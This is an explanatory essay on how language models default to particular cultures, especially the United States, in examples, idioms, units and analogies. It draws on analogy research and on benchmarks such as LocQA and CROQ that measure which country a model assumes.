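# Cultural and linguistic bias in language model outputs: idioms, examples and analogies

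## What it means for an answer to assume a culture

People often ask large language models for explanations. Explanations need examples, names, prices, measurements, dates and comparisons, and most of these are better known in some places than in others. In explanations, cultural and linguistic bias is a model's tendency to take this material from one country, usually the United States, regardless of who is reading. A biased explanation can still be factually correct and polite. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) take culture to mean learned, shared and contested patterns of meaning and practice, and they doubt that a national label sufficiently describes any one speaker or text.

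Suppose that someone asks a model how vaccines work and gives no hint of where they live. The following answer is invented:

> A vaccine is like spring training for your immune system. Before the baseball season starts, a team plays practice games that don't count, and the players learn what to expect. A vaccine does the same job with a harmless piece of the virus, so your body won't be caught off base when the real one shows up. Flu season starts around Thanksgiving, so it's best to get your shot a few weeks before. Most insurance plans cover it. Without insurance, a drugstore will charge you about $50. A sore arm is normal, but a fever over 101 degrees is a reason to call your doctor.

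Most adults in the United States could read this without noticing anything in it. Elsewhere it asks for a good deal of outside knowledge.

The comparison with spring training is an analogy, which explains something new (the target) by its likeness to something the reader is assumed to know already (the source). Here the target is the immune response, and the source is the weeks of practice games that American professional baseball teams play before their season opens. Readers who have never followed baseball, including many Americans, get no help from the analogy and have to look up spring training as well as the immune response.

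"Caught off base" means "caught unprepared". It comes from baseball, in which a fielder can put out a runner who strays from the base. The phrase is an idiom, a fixed expression whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its words, so a learner of English may know all three words and still not understand it.

Advice that uses Thanksgiving to time a flu shot assumes the reader follows the American calendar. The holiday falls on the fourth Thursday of November in the United States; Canada has a holiday of the same name in October, and most countries have none. The advice also assumes that the reader lives in the Northern Hemisphere. Flu spreads mostly in winter, which starts in June in Australia and Argentina, so a reader in Sydney who follows the advice will get the shot at the wrong time of year. For that reader, the wrong date is a more serious problem than the baseball comparison, which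 is only obscure.

The answer assumes a currency, since its dollar sign could also mean Canadian or Australian dollars. It also assumes a temperature scale. It never says that the fever of 101 degrees is in Fahrenheit (about 38.3 degrees Celsius), though the figure only makes sense as a fever on that scale. The lines about insurance and drugstores assume that the reader's country has private health plans and shops that give injections for a fee. *PETra* (2025), a collection of passages in which translators spelled out background that the original left unsaid, groups measurement with educational and administrative systems because these often have no direct equivalent in another language. In one example, a translator changes "5 degrees" to "5 degrees C".

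All of these are culture-bound references: names, foods, holidays, sports, units, institutions or practices that are familiar in some places and not in others. Translators have long dealt with them. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of quotations from Soviet comedies, uses the translation scholar Javier Franco Aixelá's term "culture-specific items" for elements that may lack an established equivalent in the new reader's culture. Such references are not peculiar to American culture. In *From Words to Worlds*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 7,959 such expressions from Chinese texts, including Grain Rain, a division of the traditional calendar that begins in April. For readers who grew up with that calendar, "around Grain Rain" dates an event as readily as "around Thanksgiving" does for an American.

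The Fahrenheit reading is probably the least realistic part of the example. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures and asked for a temperature, a distance or a price, with no clue about the user. When asked separately to guess the user's country, the models often declined, and when they named one, it was most often the United States. Yet the units they gave were mostly metric, so an American default in one respect does not imply American defaults in all others.

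### How a model comes to write such an answer

A language model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of these steps requires finding out where the reader lives. Training determines which continuations of "a vaccine is like" are more probable than others.

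Training runs in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pre-training, developers train the model on an immense quantity of text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained specifically to answer requests. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written example answers. In the next stage, preference training, people judge the model's answers, and the algorithm makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes a common version that uses ranked answers, with a last stage that rewards output that a program can verify as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The result is an instruction-tuned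 model, the kind most people use in a chatbot.

Culture can enter through the web pages used for training, the people who write the example answers or the people who judge answers, and researchers disagree about where most of it enters. Rewards computed by a program offer little correction, because a program that can check a sum has no comparable way to check whether a reference to baseball suits the reader.

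### Language and locale

A Spanish translation of the vaccine answer would probably lose the idiom and keep everything else. Sharing a language doesn't mean sharing a culture, and one language usually covers many locales (places together with their language, laws, units and customs). French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026, *Location Not Found*), including Switzerland and Haiti. *Location Not Found* also reports that a model asked in Spanish for the national emergency number gave 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a Madrid doctor, a health worker in a Mexican village or someone ill in Argentina, and that clinical norms and available resources differ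 among the three.

A model may associate a language with the wrong country even when the prompt specifies the right one. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, asked three models to translate American school mathematics problems and adapt them for particular countries. Some of the Bengali versions, meant for pupils in India, gave prices in taka, the currency of Bangladesh, where Bengali is also spoken.

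Language still carries some cultural information. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers asked models questions in several languages, translated the answers into English, and had another model guess the culture behind each one. Most guesses matched the language of the original question. But the categories were very broad. "Latin American" does not distinguish Mexico from Argentina, a distinction needed to give the right emergency number. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, asked to explain neural networks to an educated non-specialist, used a different analogy in each of three languages, including dart throwing in German. This is evidence against a single American default for every language, but it comes from one prompt, and darts is at least as much a British game as a German one.

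### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can have correct information about a place and still not use it in an answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can answer, from its propensities, or what it assumes when a question leaves something open. In their collection, a model asked in French "When was the constitution signed?" gave the date of the American one, 17 September 1787, although it presumably had information about French constitutions too.

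As with the pumpkins, chatbots can define a word one way and treat it differently in use. *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (Barkin, 2026) describes tests of three chatbots on the Indonesian word *malu*. Dictionaries often translate it as "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, such as a young person might feel when speaking out of turn before elders. The chatbots included this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when a scenario merely contained the word, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion for the individual to manage. This judgement is Barkin's own reading of the replies.

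A quiz that asks "What is the custom in country X?" tests a model's knowledge, but it also names the country, which people who live there rarely do in ordinary questions. A model can therefore score well on the quiz and still use a baseball analogy in the next conversation. Models also know more about some cultures than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Prompting a model to use cultural knowledge will not help if it lacks that knowledge.

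### Unfamiliar references and offensive ones

A reference to spring training fails to communicate with readers who don't know the term, but it gives nobody reason to take offence. A stereotype is a different fault, and a reader may understand it perfectly well. If a model learned that the user was Indian and then explained vaccines through cricket, priced them in rupees and dated the flu season from Diwali, each reference might be familiar, but the answer could still read as a caricature of what Indians care about. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that bias is not automatically bad, because every use of language presents the world from some perspective, and adopting a local one can be what a reader needs. They treat the spread of stereotypes as a harm in its own right.

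One fault can also replace the other. Veselovsky and colleagues found that telling a model the user's country made its answers fit that country better, but made its stories more stereotyped and more alike. Suchdev and Lovato's title comes from an Easter egg hunt that a model turned into an activity for Eid, the Muslim festival. Every word of the result would be familiar to a Muslim pupil, but the custom belongs to another religion.

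### Shutting readers out and stripping culture away

Editors have two main ways to handle a cultural reference that will not work for readers elsewhere. Localisation replaces it with one familiar to a particular group of readers. Generalisation replaces it with something broader, such as "a holiday" for "Thanksgiving". Suchdev and Lovato labelled thousands of such changes. In one of their examples, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon five dollars for a tooth in the original English problem, while Carmela gets five euros in Claude's Sicilian version. Claude localises the name and currency, keeps the number so that the sum still works, and leaves the tooth fairy unchanged. The label "localised" records only that a reference was replaced, not whether the replacement suits the pupils.

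An answer that adapts too little to its reader's culture shuts the reader out, as the vaccine answer does, but adapting too much produces text that belongs to no culture. Han and colleagues collected a proverb that literally means a good horse does not turn back to eat old grass. The English translation they print beside it keeps the advice but replaces the horse with a good man who never looks back once he has moved on. That may be acceptable in a film subtitle, but an explanation often relies on its image. Cutting spring training from the vaccine answer without replacing it would leave the answer shorter and still correct, but harder to picture. This loss of variety is flattening, and localisation can also cause it if a model keeps using the same few local names and dishes.

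### Who is affected, and how much

Students are the most obviously affected. Suchdev and Lovato draw on education research to describe two separate problems. Working out an unfamiliar setting leaves students less working memory for the mathematics, and they may conclude that the exercise was written for someone else. Idioms add difficulty for people reading in a second language. Models also have less text to learn from in small languages, and less from small countries that share a big language. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers to French questions under-represented Haiti and Mali, and answers to Spanish questions under-represented Honduras and Bolivia.

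The harm from a single answer is usually slight. A reader skips a baseball analogy or converts a temperature, and loses perhaps half a minute. Advice that assumes the wrong flu season is worse, but a local clinic would soon correct it. Other assumptions are harder to notice. Barkin describes an Indonesian friend who asked ChatGPT about a family dispute and was told, in faultless Indonesian, to put his own preferences first and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries. The friend noticed the assumption, but Barkin worries that many people would not, because a chatbot's advice comes in the reader's own language and, unlike a foreign film, has no visible origin.

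Repetition makes the problem larger. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. Any one of those replies is fine on its own. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and without a matching set of human answers nobody can tell how much of the sameness is peculiar to machines. Still, a habit that would be trivial in one author matters more in a system that supplies a large share of what people read. Suchdev and Lovato cite a 2024 survey in which 37% of teachers across OECD countries already used generative AI for their work, and an Indian government programme that has used AI to translate textbooks for the first two grades from English into 22 languages. A teacher who checks one adapted problem,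 about a Sicilian girl with euros, has no reason to object, because the narrowing is visible only when hundreds of the problems are compared.

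## Theory: can any analogy be understood everywhere?

Advice to use "universally accessible" examples assumes that some comparisons work for every reader. If such comparisons existed, a model would not need information about where the reader lives. Whether they exist depends on what a reader must already know to follow an analogy, and psychologists have a fairly detailed account of that.

### How a reader works out an analogy

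In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner starts from the fact that a good analogy can link two things that look nothing alike. Her main example compares an atom (the target) to the solar system (the source, which Gentner calls the "base").

Her account depends on a distinction between attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one thing, as when the sun is yellow. A relation holds between two or more things, as when a planet revolves around the sun. A reader who hears that the atom is like the solar system then does roughly the following, though not always in this order:

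1. The reader pairs the objects. The sun goes with the nucleus, and a planet goes with an electron.
2. The reader drops the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. The reader keeps relations between the objects. The planet revolves around the sun, so the electron revolves around the nucleus. In symbols, a relation R(b₁, b₂) in the source becomes R(t₁, t₂) in the target.
4. Where there are many relations, the reader prefers those that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

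Systematicity explains why readers carry the difference in mass between the sun and a planet over to the atom, but not the difference in temperature. Mass is part of a system with attraction and orbit. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature plays no part in that system. Physicists write the connections as F = Gmm′/R², where the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The electric force in the atom follows an equation of the same form, with charges in place of masses. Few readers know either equation, but Gentner thinks a vague sense of the connections is enough.

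There is some evidence that people interpret analogies by aligning relations. Gentner asked participants to explain in writing comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges rated each statement as an attribute or a relation. Participants wrote more relations than attributes, and they found an analogy more apt when they had written more relations for it. Gentner's overview of the field, *Analogy* (2025), reports general agreement that people align relations, although researchers still dispute whether analogies about causes need a separate process.

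The same steps apply to the vaccine answer. The reader keeps only the idea that spring training comes first and prepares the team, and drops the bats, the gloves and most of the rules. The remaining relations are not specifically American. A choir rehearsal or a fire drill has them too, so an editor can replace spring training and keep the explanation.

### Missing sources and misleading ones

Suppose a model describes a backup generator as the relief pitcher of a hospital's power supply. In baseball, a relief pitcher takes over when the starting pitcher tires or plays badly. A reader who has never seen the game can't apply that relationship to the generator, so the comparison adds nothing, although the reader at least knows that something is missing.

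A source that the reader knows differently can cause more misunderstanding. Suppose that a model calls a structural engineer the owl of a building project. In many English children's stories, the other animals go to the owl for advice that keeps them out of trouble. In parts of Mexico and Kenya, people traditionally hear an owl's call near a house as a sign that someone there will die. A reader who knows the owl this way could conclude that a visit from the engineer means the building is about to fall down. The reader would be reasoning correctly from an owl that has different relations from the writer's.

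Gentner's structure-mapping theory allows for this kind of error, because the reader builds the inferences before judging whether they are plausible. Someone who knows what engineers do will reject the conclusion at once, but people who need the explanation know less about the target, so they are the least able to catch the mistake.

The owl example is invented, but an experiment on electricity produced a similar failure even though every participant had seen the source of the analogy. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) taught 18 students from the Boston area to picture electric current in one of three ways: as water from a reservoir, as water from a pump, or as a crowd of mice running along a corridor. Gentner and Gentner expected the reservoir to help most with combinations of batteries. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the height of the water and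 therefore the pressure at the outlet, while placing them side by side leaves the pressure unchanged. Voltage behaves the same way when batteries are connected end to end or side by side.

The reservoir group showed no clear advantage on side-by-side batteries. When Gentner and Gentner checked the students' answers about water itself, they found that the reservoir group had scored only 35% on questions about its rate of flow. The students had applied their ideas about water to electricity, but those ideas were wrong. In a companion experiment, the researchers kept only the people who thought of electricity as water and also understood reservoirs. These people handled batteries better than resistors (parts that restrict the current), as the theory predicts, but there were only seven of them, so the result is suggestive at most. Still, if Boston students can misunderstand an analogy with water,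 a writer cannot assume that an analogy will work just because everyone has seen its source.

### The case for shared ground

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the best-known case for shared sources in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). Their conceptual metaphor theory holds that people understand abstract matters through concrete ones, and that many of these metaphors begin with bodily experience. Pouring water into a glass raises the level, and adding stones to a pile makes it higher, so quantity and height go together in nearly everyone's experience, and English speakers talk about prices going up. Gentner and Clement give "rising and falling GNP" as an example of such a system of extended meanings.

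A metaphor in everyday speech does not prove that speakers think in terms of it, so psychologists have looked for effects on behaviour, most often using metaphors for time. Núñez and Cooperrider review this work in *The tangle of space and time in human cognition* (2013). In one test, people had to decide whether "moving Wednesday's meeting forward" put it on Monday or Friday, and riding on a train influenced their answers. Other experiments found that thinking about space affected thinking about time more than the reverse, as expected if space is the metaphor's source and time its target.

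Zoltán Kövecses, a linguist who compares metaphors across languages, found a similar pattern for anger. Speakers of English, Hungarian, Japanese and Chinese all describe an angry person as a container under pressure. Kövecses connects this image with anger's effects on the body, such as a faster pulse and flushed skin. But the contents vary. English speakers often imagine a hot liquid, while Chinese speakers often talk of *qi*, a vital energy that resembles a gas. In Kövecses's view, languages agree most on the general image and differ in the details. Foreign readers are therefore more likely to understand a writer who says that pressure builds until something gives way than one who says that somebody blew a gasket.

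Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard, also linguists, hold that about 65 simple meanings can be expressed by a word or set phrase in every language, and they try to define other words using only these. The list includes "someone", "good", "know", "want", "happen", "before", "inside", "because" and "if". Several of these are relations of the kind that a reader carries from an analogy's source to its target. If Wierzbicka and Goddard are right, any language can express the reasoning in an analogy. But their list has very few objects that could serve as a source, and leaves out even the sun and the reservoir, as well as the owl and the relief pitcher.

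### The case against, and the replies

The best-known evidence against a universal bodily metaphor also concerns time. English speakers talk as if the future were in front of them, seemingly because people walk toward places they have yet to reach. *With the Future Behind Them* (Núñez and Sweetser, 2006) presents evidence from the language and gestures of Aymara speakers in the high Andes that they treat the past as in front of them and the future as behind. The usual explanation is that people have already seen the past and cannot see the future.

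Some communities do not arrange time around the body. Núñez and Cooperrider describe the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, for whom the past is downhill and the future uphill, whichever way a person faces. For people in Pormpuraaw, Australia, time runs from east to west. *Back to the future* (2019) concludes that if people everywhere share the experience of walking forward, that experience cannot explain why they arrange time differently.

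A language's stock phrases can also mislead an outsider about how its speakers think. Arabic, like English, has expressions that put the future ahead. In *When You Think About It, Your Past Is in Front of You*, de la Fuente, Santiago and colleagues (2014) showed Moroccan Arabic speakers a drawing of a figure with one box in front and another behind, and asked where a past and a future event belonged. But the Moroccans tended to put the past event in front, while Spanish speakers put the future event there. The researchers propose that people place in front whichever of the two their culture pays more attention to. A translator who checked only whether Arabic has a phrase for "the years ahead" would find one and miss this difference.

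Defenders of shared metaphor can reply that people everywhere use space to picture time, though the direction varies. Núñez and Cooperrider found no systematic report of a culture that never treats time as space. Even speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre, an Australian language with no spatial metaphors for time, show a spatial picture of it in their gestures. Lakoff seems to have been untroubled by the Aymara. According to the Taipei Times (2005), he thought there was a strong possibility that other peoples picture time as the Aymara do.

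The reply is a good one, because a person both walks and looks forward, so the same body can support either arrangement. However, it does not let a writer predict which arrangement a given reader uses. The body may also not fully explain the Aymara arrangement. *Facing the Sunrise* reports that the Aymara also use their words for "front" and "back" to mean east and west, and links this to their cosmology. But research on how people speak and gesture does not show that they would misunderstand another arrangement, and many Aymara speakers also know Spanish, in which the future is ahead.

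The list of universal word meanings has critics. Daniel Everett, a linguist who lived with the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon, reported that their language has no number words and no word for "all", although "one" and "all" are both on the list. Wierzbicka replied that a single word can have two meanings, and that a linguist who always translates it the same way will miss one of them. That is possible, but it makes the claim of universality hard to refute, because a determined defender can attribute almost any missing meaning to a word the language already has.

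A wider objection is that psychologists mostly study Western people. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Many participants were students, and researchers often wrote about "people" without saying that nearly all of theirs were Western.

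Some of the differences Henrich and colleagues describe would affect ordinary explanations. English speakers usually locate things by left and right, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, use fixed directions such as north. In one experiment, participants saw an arrow that pointed to their right, which was north, and then turned around to face a second table with two arrows. When asked which one matched the first, Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed right, and Tzeltal speakers chose the one that pointed north. Researchers still argue over how to interpret the result, but a writer who uses left and right in a comparison plainly assumes more about readers than that their bodies have two sides.

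Knowledge of animals varies too. American undergraduates consider a robin a typical bird because it looks like many other birds. Itza Maya villagers consider a wild turkey typical because it is important in their culture. Both groups know what a bird is, but an explanation that begins "like any ordinary bird" would make them think of different birds.

The example that made this research famous, the Müller-Lyer illusion, is now disputed. In the illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Henrich and colleagues used data from the 1960s in which American undergraduates saw a strong illusion and San foragers of the Kalahari saw none. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion. It also occurs in other animals and in people born blind, and older studies disagree about which groups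 see it most strongly. In reply, *Beyond Muller-Lyer* reports that people in rural Namibia, a Namibian town, and the UK and US differed on several other illusions. The dispute does not affect the figures on who took part in psychology experiments.

Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share a good deal. Their list of similarities includes recognition of basic facial expressions and a rough sense of quantity.

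Their objection also applies to research on analogy, since Gentner and Gentner's participants were American students. But the ability to compare relations is probably not limited to Western cultures. Gentner's 2025 overview describes evidence of it in infants and, to a lesser degree, in chimpanzees and bonobos. It is safer to assume that readers everywhere can reason by analogy than that they all know the subject a particular analogy draws on.

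### Sources that might work almost anywhere

The body and simple physics are obvious sources of analogies that people everywhere might understand. A vaccine, for example, could be compared with a callus. Light rubbing thickens the skin of a hand, so harder work later does not blister it. Most readers can check this against their own hands, and the analogy preserves the important relation, which is that mild exposure protects against severe exposure.

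Comparing a vaccine to a callus can mislead. A callus protects against any kind of rubbing, while a measles vaccine protects against measles. A reader who applies everything about calluses to vaccines might expect one injection to guard against every disease. Baseball practice is closer to vaccination in this respect, because players practise for a particular game.

Analogies to simple physics also become unreliable when they require more than a rough idea of the physics. Gentner uses the comparison "Heat is like water" to explain why a warm house loses heat in cold weather. The reader only needs to know that water flows out of a punctured container. Using water to explain electric circuits requires the reader to know what happens to flow and pressure at several points in a pipe, which the Boston students got wrong. Readers' bodies also differ, so "As plain as what is in front of your eyes"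 is a poor explanation for someone who cannot see.

Shared sources also cover a limited range of subjects. The body provides good sources for pressure, balance and fatigue, but it is hard to find one for insurance or a digital signature. A writer who uses only the few sources that everybody shares will end up repeating them. Many of the models' metaphors for time used a river, which is about as accessible as a source can be, so avoiding American references does not by itself prevent flattening.

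Cooking and carrying are nearly universal, and they also provide material for analogies. Cooking has steps that depend on one another, irreversible changes, and ingredients whose absence spoils the result. Under the systematicity principle, connected causes like these make better analogies. For example, being unable to unboil an egg illustrates an irreversible chemical change quite well.

But a practice can exist in every society without every person knowing it well. Henrich and colleagues left cooking, trade and play out of their review partly because researchers usually lack comparable data on individuals. For example, "an algorithm is like a recipe" works if the reader thinks of a recipe as a fixed list of exact instructions. Someone who learned to cook by watching a parent and judges quantities by eye may know far more about cooking than the writer and still wrongly conclude that an algorithm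 leaves room for taste. If the analogy names a dish or an oven, even fewer readers will understand it.

Carrying gives a writer fewer details to use in an analogy, but readers are less likely to misread it. Whether people carry loads on their heads, on their backs or in their arms, two can move a pile of bricks faster than one. This explains why a computer might divide a task among several processors, but the writer would have to add something about the bricks to explain what happens when one processor must wait for another's result.

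A writer can describe the source of an analogy in the explanation, so that readers don't need to know it already. In Gentner and Gentner's study, students read a page about something none of them had experienced, mice racing along a corridor while a loudspeaker urged them on. The loudspeaker stood for a battery and a narrow gate for a resistor. Two gates side by side let more mice through than one, just as two resistors side by side let more current through than one.

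The invented mouse analogy worked surprisingly well. Current rises with two side-by-side resistors, and on one set of questions, 93% of the mouse group's answers had it rising or staying the same, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined. The mouse group also did better on a second task with the same circuits, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The mouse analogy even helped with side-by-side batteries on one of the two tasks, though the researchers had expected the reservoir analogy to work best there.

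The described analogies also had drawbacks. Nobody in the mouse group recognised that current is the same at every point in a series circuit, while the reservoir group got this right 40% of the time. The students had to read a full page before they could use the analogy, and Gentner and Gentner suspected that a single page had not persuaded all of them to adopt it. The mouse group had seven members, all from the same part of one country, so the experiment shows that a described source can work, but not that it works across cultures.

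A described source can be much shorter than a page. For vaccines, it might go like this:

> Guards at a gate have never seen a certain thief. Someone shows them the coat he always wears. When he comes, they recognise the coat and stop him before he gets inside.

This takes about thirty words and needs no knowledge of baseball. Unlike the callus analogy, it makes clear that the protection is against one particular thief. It also lets the reader infer that a thief who changes his coat may get past, which is a fair first explanation of why some vaccines need updating. But the reader still has to know about guards, gates and thieves, just as the students had to know about corridors and loudspeakers. Describing a source shifts the assumptions to more familiar things but cannot remove them altogether, and for someone who follows baseball, "spring training" would have been quicker.

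In theory, a briefly described source with common ingredients looks like the best choice when the reader could be anyone, while a local comparison may well be better when the writer knows who the reader is. Theory can identify the relations a reader needs and give reasons to suspect that some readers lack them. It cannot show what share of readers in Lagos or La Paz would understand the guards and the coat, or whether more would understand the callus. Researchers have to ask readers, and the answers may surprise them, as they surprised Gentner and Gentner, who had thought their reservoirs were easy to understand.

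## Experiments on the country a model assumes when none is named

Researchers can test which country a model assumes by leaving the country out of a question and seeing which one the answer fits. Some ask for a fact that differs from place to place, such as the legal drinking age. Others tell the model to pick a place and describe something there, such as its traditional dances. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree, with one reporting a bias toward the United States and the other a preference for Japan.

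### Facts that change at the border

LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, has 44 questions on subjects such as the drinking age, the shape of a stop sign, the number of seats in parliament and the plugs in people's homes. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 locales. The translations had to leave the country ambiguous, so in Hebrew, for example, the annotators used a general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's. The researchers put each question to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no instructions and no information about the user.

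The American answer is sometimes right in other countries too. Mor-Lan and colleagues give Indonesia's drinking age as 21, the same as in the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may not be assuming anything about America. Their measure of global bias subtracts such coincidences:

> global bias = P(observed) − P(expected)

P(observed) is the share of questions for which the model's response includes the US answer. P(expected) is the share for which the US answer is correct, averaged over the locales that use the language.

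Here is an example with invented numbers. LocQA assigns two locales to Indonesian, Indonesia and Malaysia. Suppose the US answer is right in both for 11 of the 44 questions and in neither for the rest. P(expected) is then 11/44, or 0.25. If a model includes the US answer in 22 of its 44 Indonesian responses, P(observed) is 0.50 and the bias is 0.25. A model that gave only correct local answers would score zero.

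Across the 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, the average bias was 0.24. Half of the responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4.

Part of that range may reflect how readily each model gives a concrete answer. The labelling software found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of responses, with individual models ranging from 5% to 51%. Models that gave concrete answers more often also had higher bias scores, because a response without an answer cannot contain the American one. When Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores without the responses that had neither answer, the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

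### Four kinds of American answer

A response counts toward the bias even if it also contains the correct local answer, so Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the responses by how the model treated the American answer.

| Type | What the response does | Average share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives a correct local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% |
| Selection | Chooses, from several valid local answers, the one that matches the American | 8.7% |
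| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the United States | 1.4% |

Erasure is the worst of these for a reader because the response doesn't contain the correct answer, as when the French question about the constitution got the American date. But erasure is much less common than intrusion, which is often only a distraction. One model, asked in Korean for "my international phone code", said that it depended on the user's location and listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. This counts as American bias, even though the reply also lists Japan and is sensible when the user's location is unknown.

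The formula also penalises complete answers. The United States is one of LocQA's 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a Spanish response that correctly listed the emergency number for all 20 would include the US answer and raise the score.

An answer can also fit more than one country. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number when answering in Spanish may have assumed the United States, or may have guessed that the user was in Mexico, which also uses 911 and has more Spanish speakers than any other country.

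The bias varied by subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and public services and 0.23 for questions about language, but 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law. The two low figures rest on three questions each, so they could easily change with different questions.

Some of the questions also sound American in any language. They ask when "middle schoolers" go back to school, whether drivers may turn right on a red light, whether jaywalking can lead to a fine, and when the declaration of independence was signed. The annotators were told to translate as directly as they could. A model that gives an American answer may be responding partly to the fact that Americans are especially likely to ask the question. This would not explain American answers to questions about emergency numbers or currency, but it could inflate the average.

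### Large and small countries that share a language

LocQA also measures which countries a model favours within one language. Mor-Lan and colleagues divide each locale's share of the matching answers by the share it would have if the model treated all the language's locales equally. A score of 0.8 for Bolivia would mean that Bolivian answers appeared 80% as often as they would under equal treatment.

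In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Nicaragua, El Salvador, Honduras and Bolivia scored below 1. In English, the models over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, France scored higher than Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Population explained 41% of the variation in scores under the best fit, which was logarithmic: a locale's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. A straight-line fit explained 14%.

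Perhaps a model should not treat all locales alike. A question in Spanish is much more likely to come from Mexico than from Honduras, so a model that has to guess will be right more often if it guesses Mexico. The models favoured large countries far less than their populations would justify. But a model that always guesses Mexico is wrong for every Honduran user, so asking where the user lives is much better than guessing.

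### When the model has to choose a place

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models open-ended questions about culture. Their test, CROQ, has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from etiquette and folk tales to labour markets. A typical question is what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The researchers put the questions to eight models in 24 languages, or 31,680 prompts per model, and used another model to list the countries in each reply.

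Countries where the language of the question is official made up between 43% and 78% of references, depending on the model. Among the other countries, Japan and the United States were referred to much more often than India, China and France.

| Model | Countries where the language is official | Japan | United States | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 | 0.40 |
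| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 0.49 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 0.59 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 0.52 |

Japan leads in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini, although the paper says at one point that six models prefer Japan. The paper calls all eight "frontier" models, but GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R date from 2024, and the first two were the cheaper models in their families.

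The counts for Japan and the United States leave out each country's own language, so Japan's include the 2,893 times the models mentioned Japan in English, while the American counts exclude English. Without English and Japanese, the totals are much closer, with 10,368 references to Japan and 8,782 to the United States. Japan led in 11 of the remaining 22 languages, including Spanish, French and German, and the United States led in the other 11, including Korean, Hindi and Swahili. Chinese and Russian account for most of Japan's lead.

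So the title of the paper overstates the result. But the English figures are still surprising. When the models could have named any country, they mentioned the United States only 2,028 times in English, less often than Japan, even though the United States supplies so much of the English text on the web.

### How evenly the references are spread

A count of countries says little about variety. One model might describe Japan a thousand times and 99 other countries once each, while another divides its answers evenly among the same hundred. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measure the difference with entropy, which is high when the references are spread evenly and low when they bunch on a few countries. The usual formula is:

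> H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one country's share of the references, and the sum runs over all the countries that the model named.

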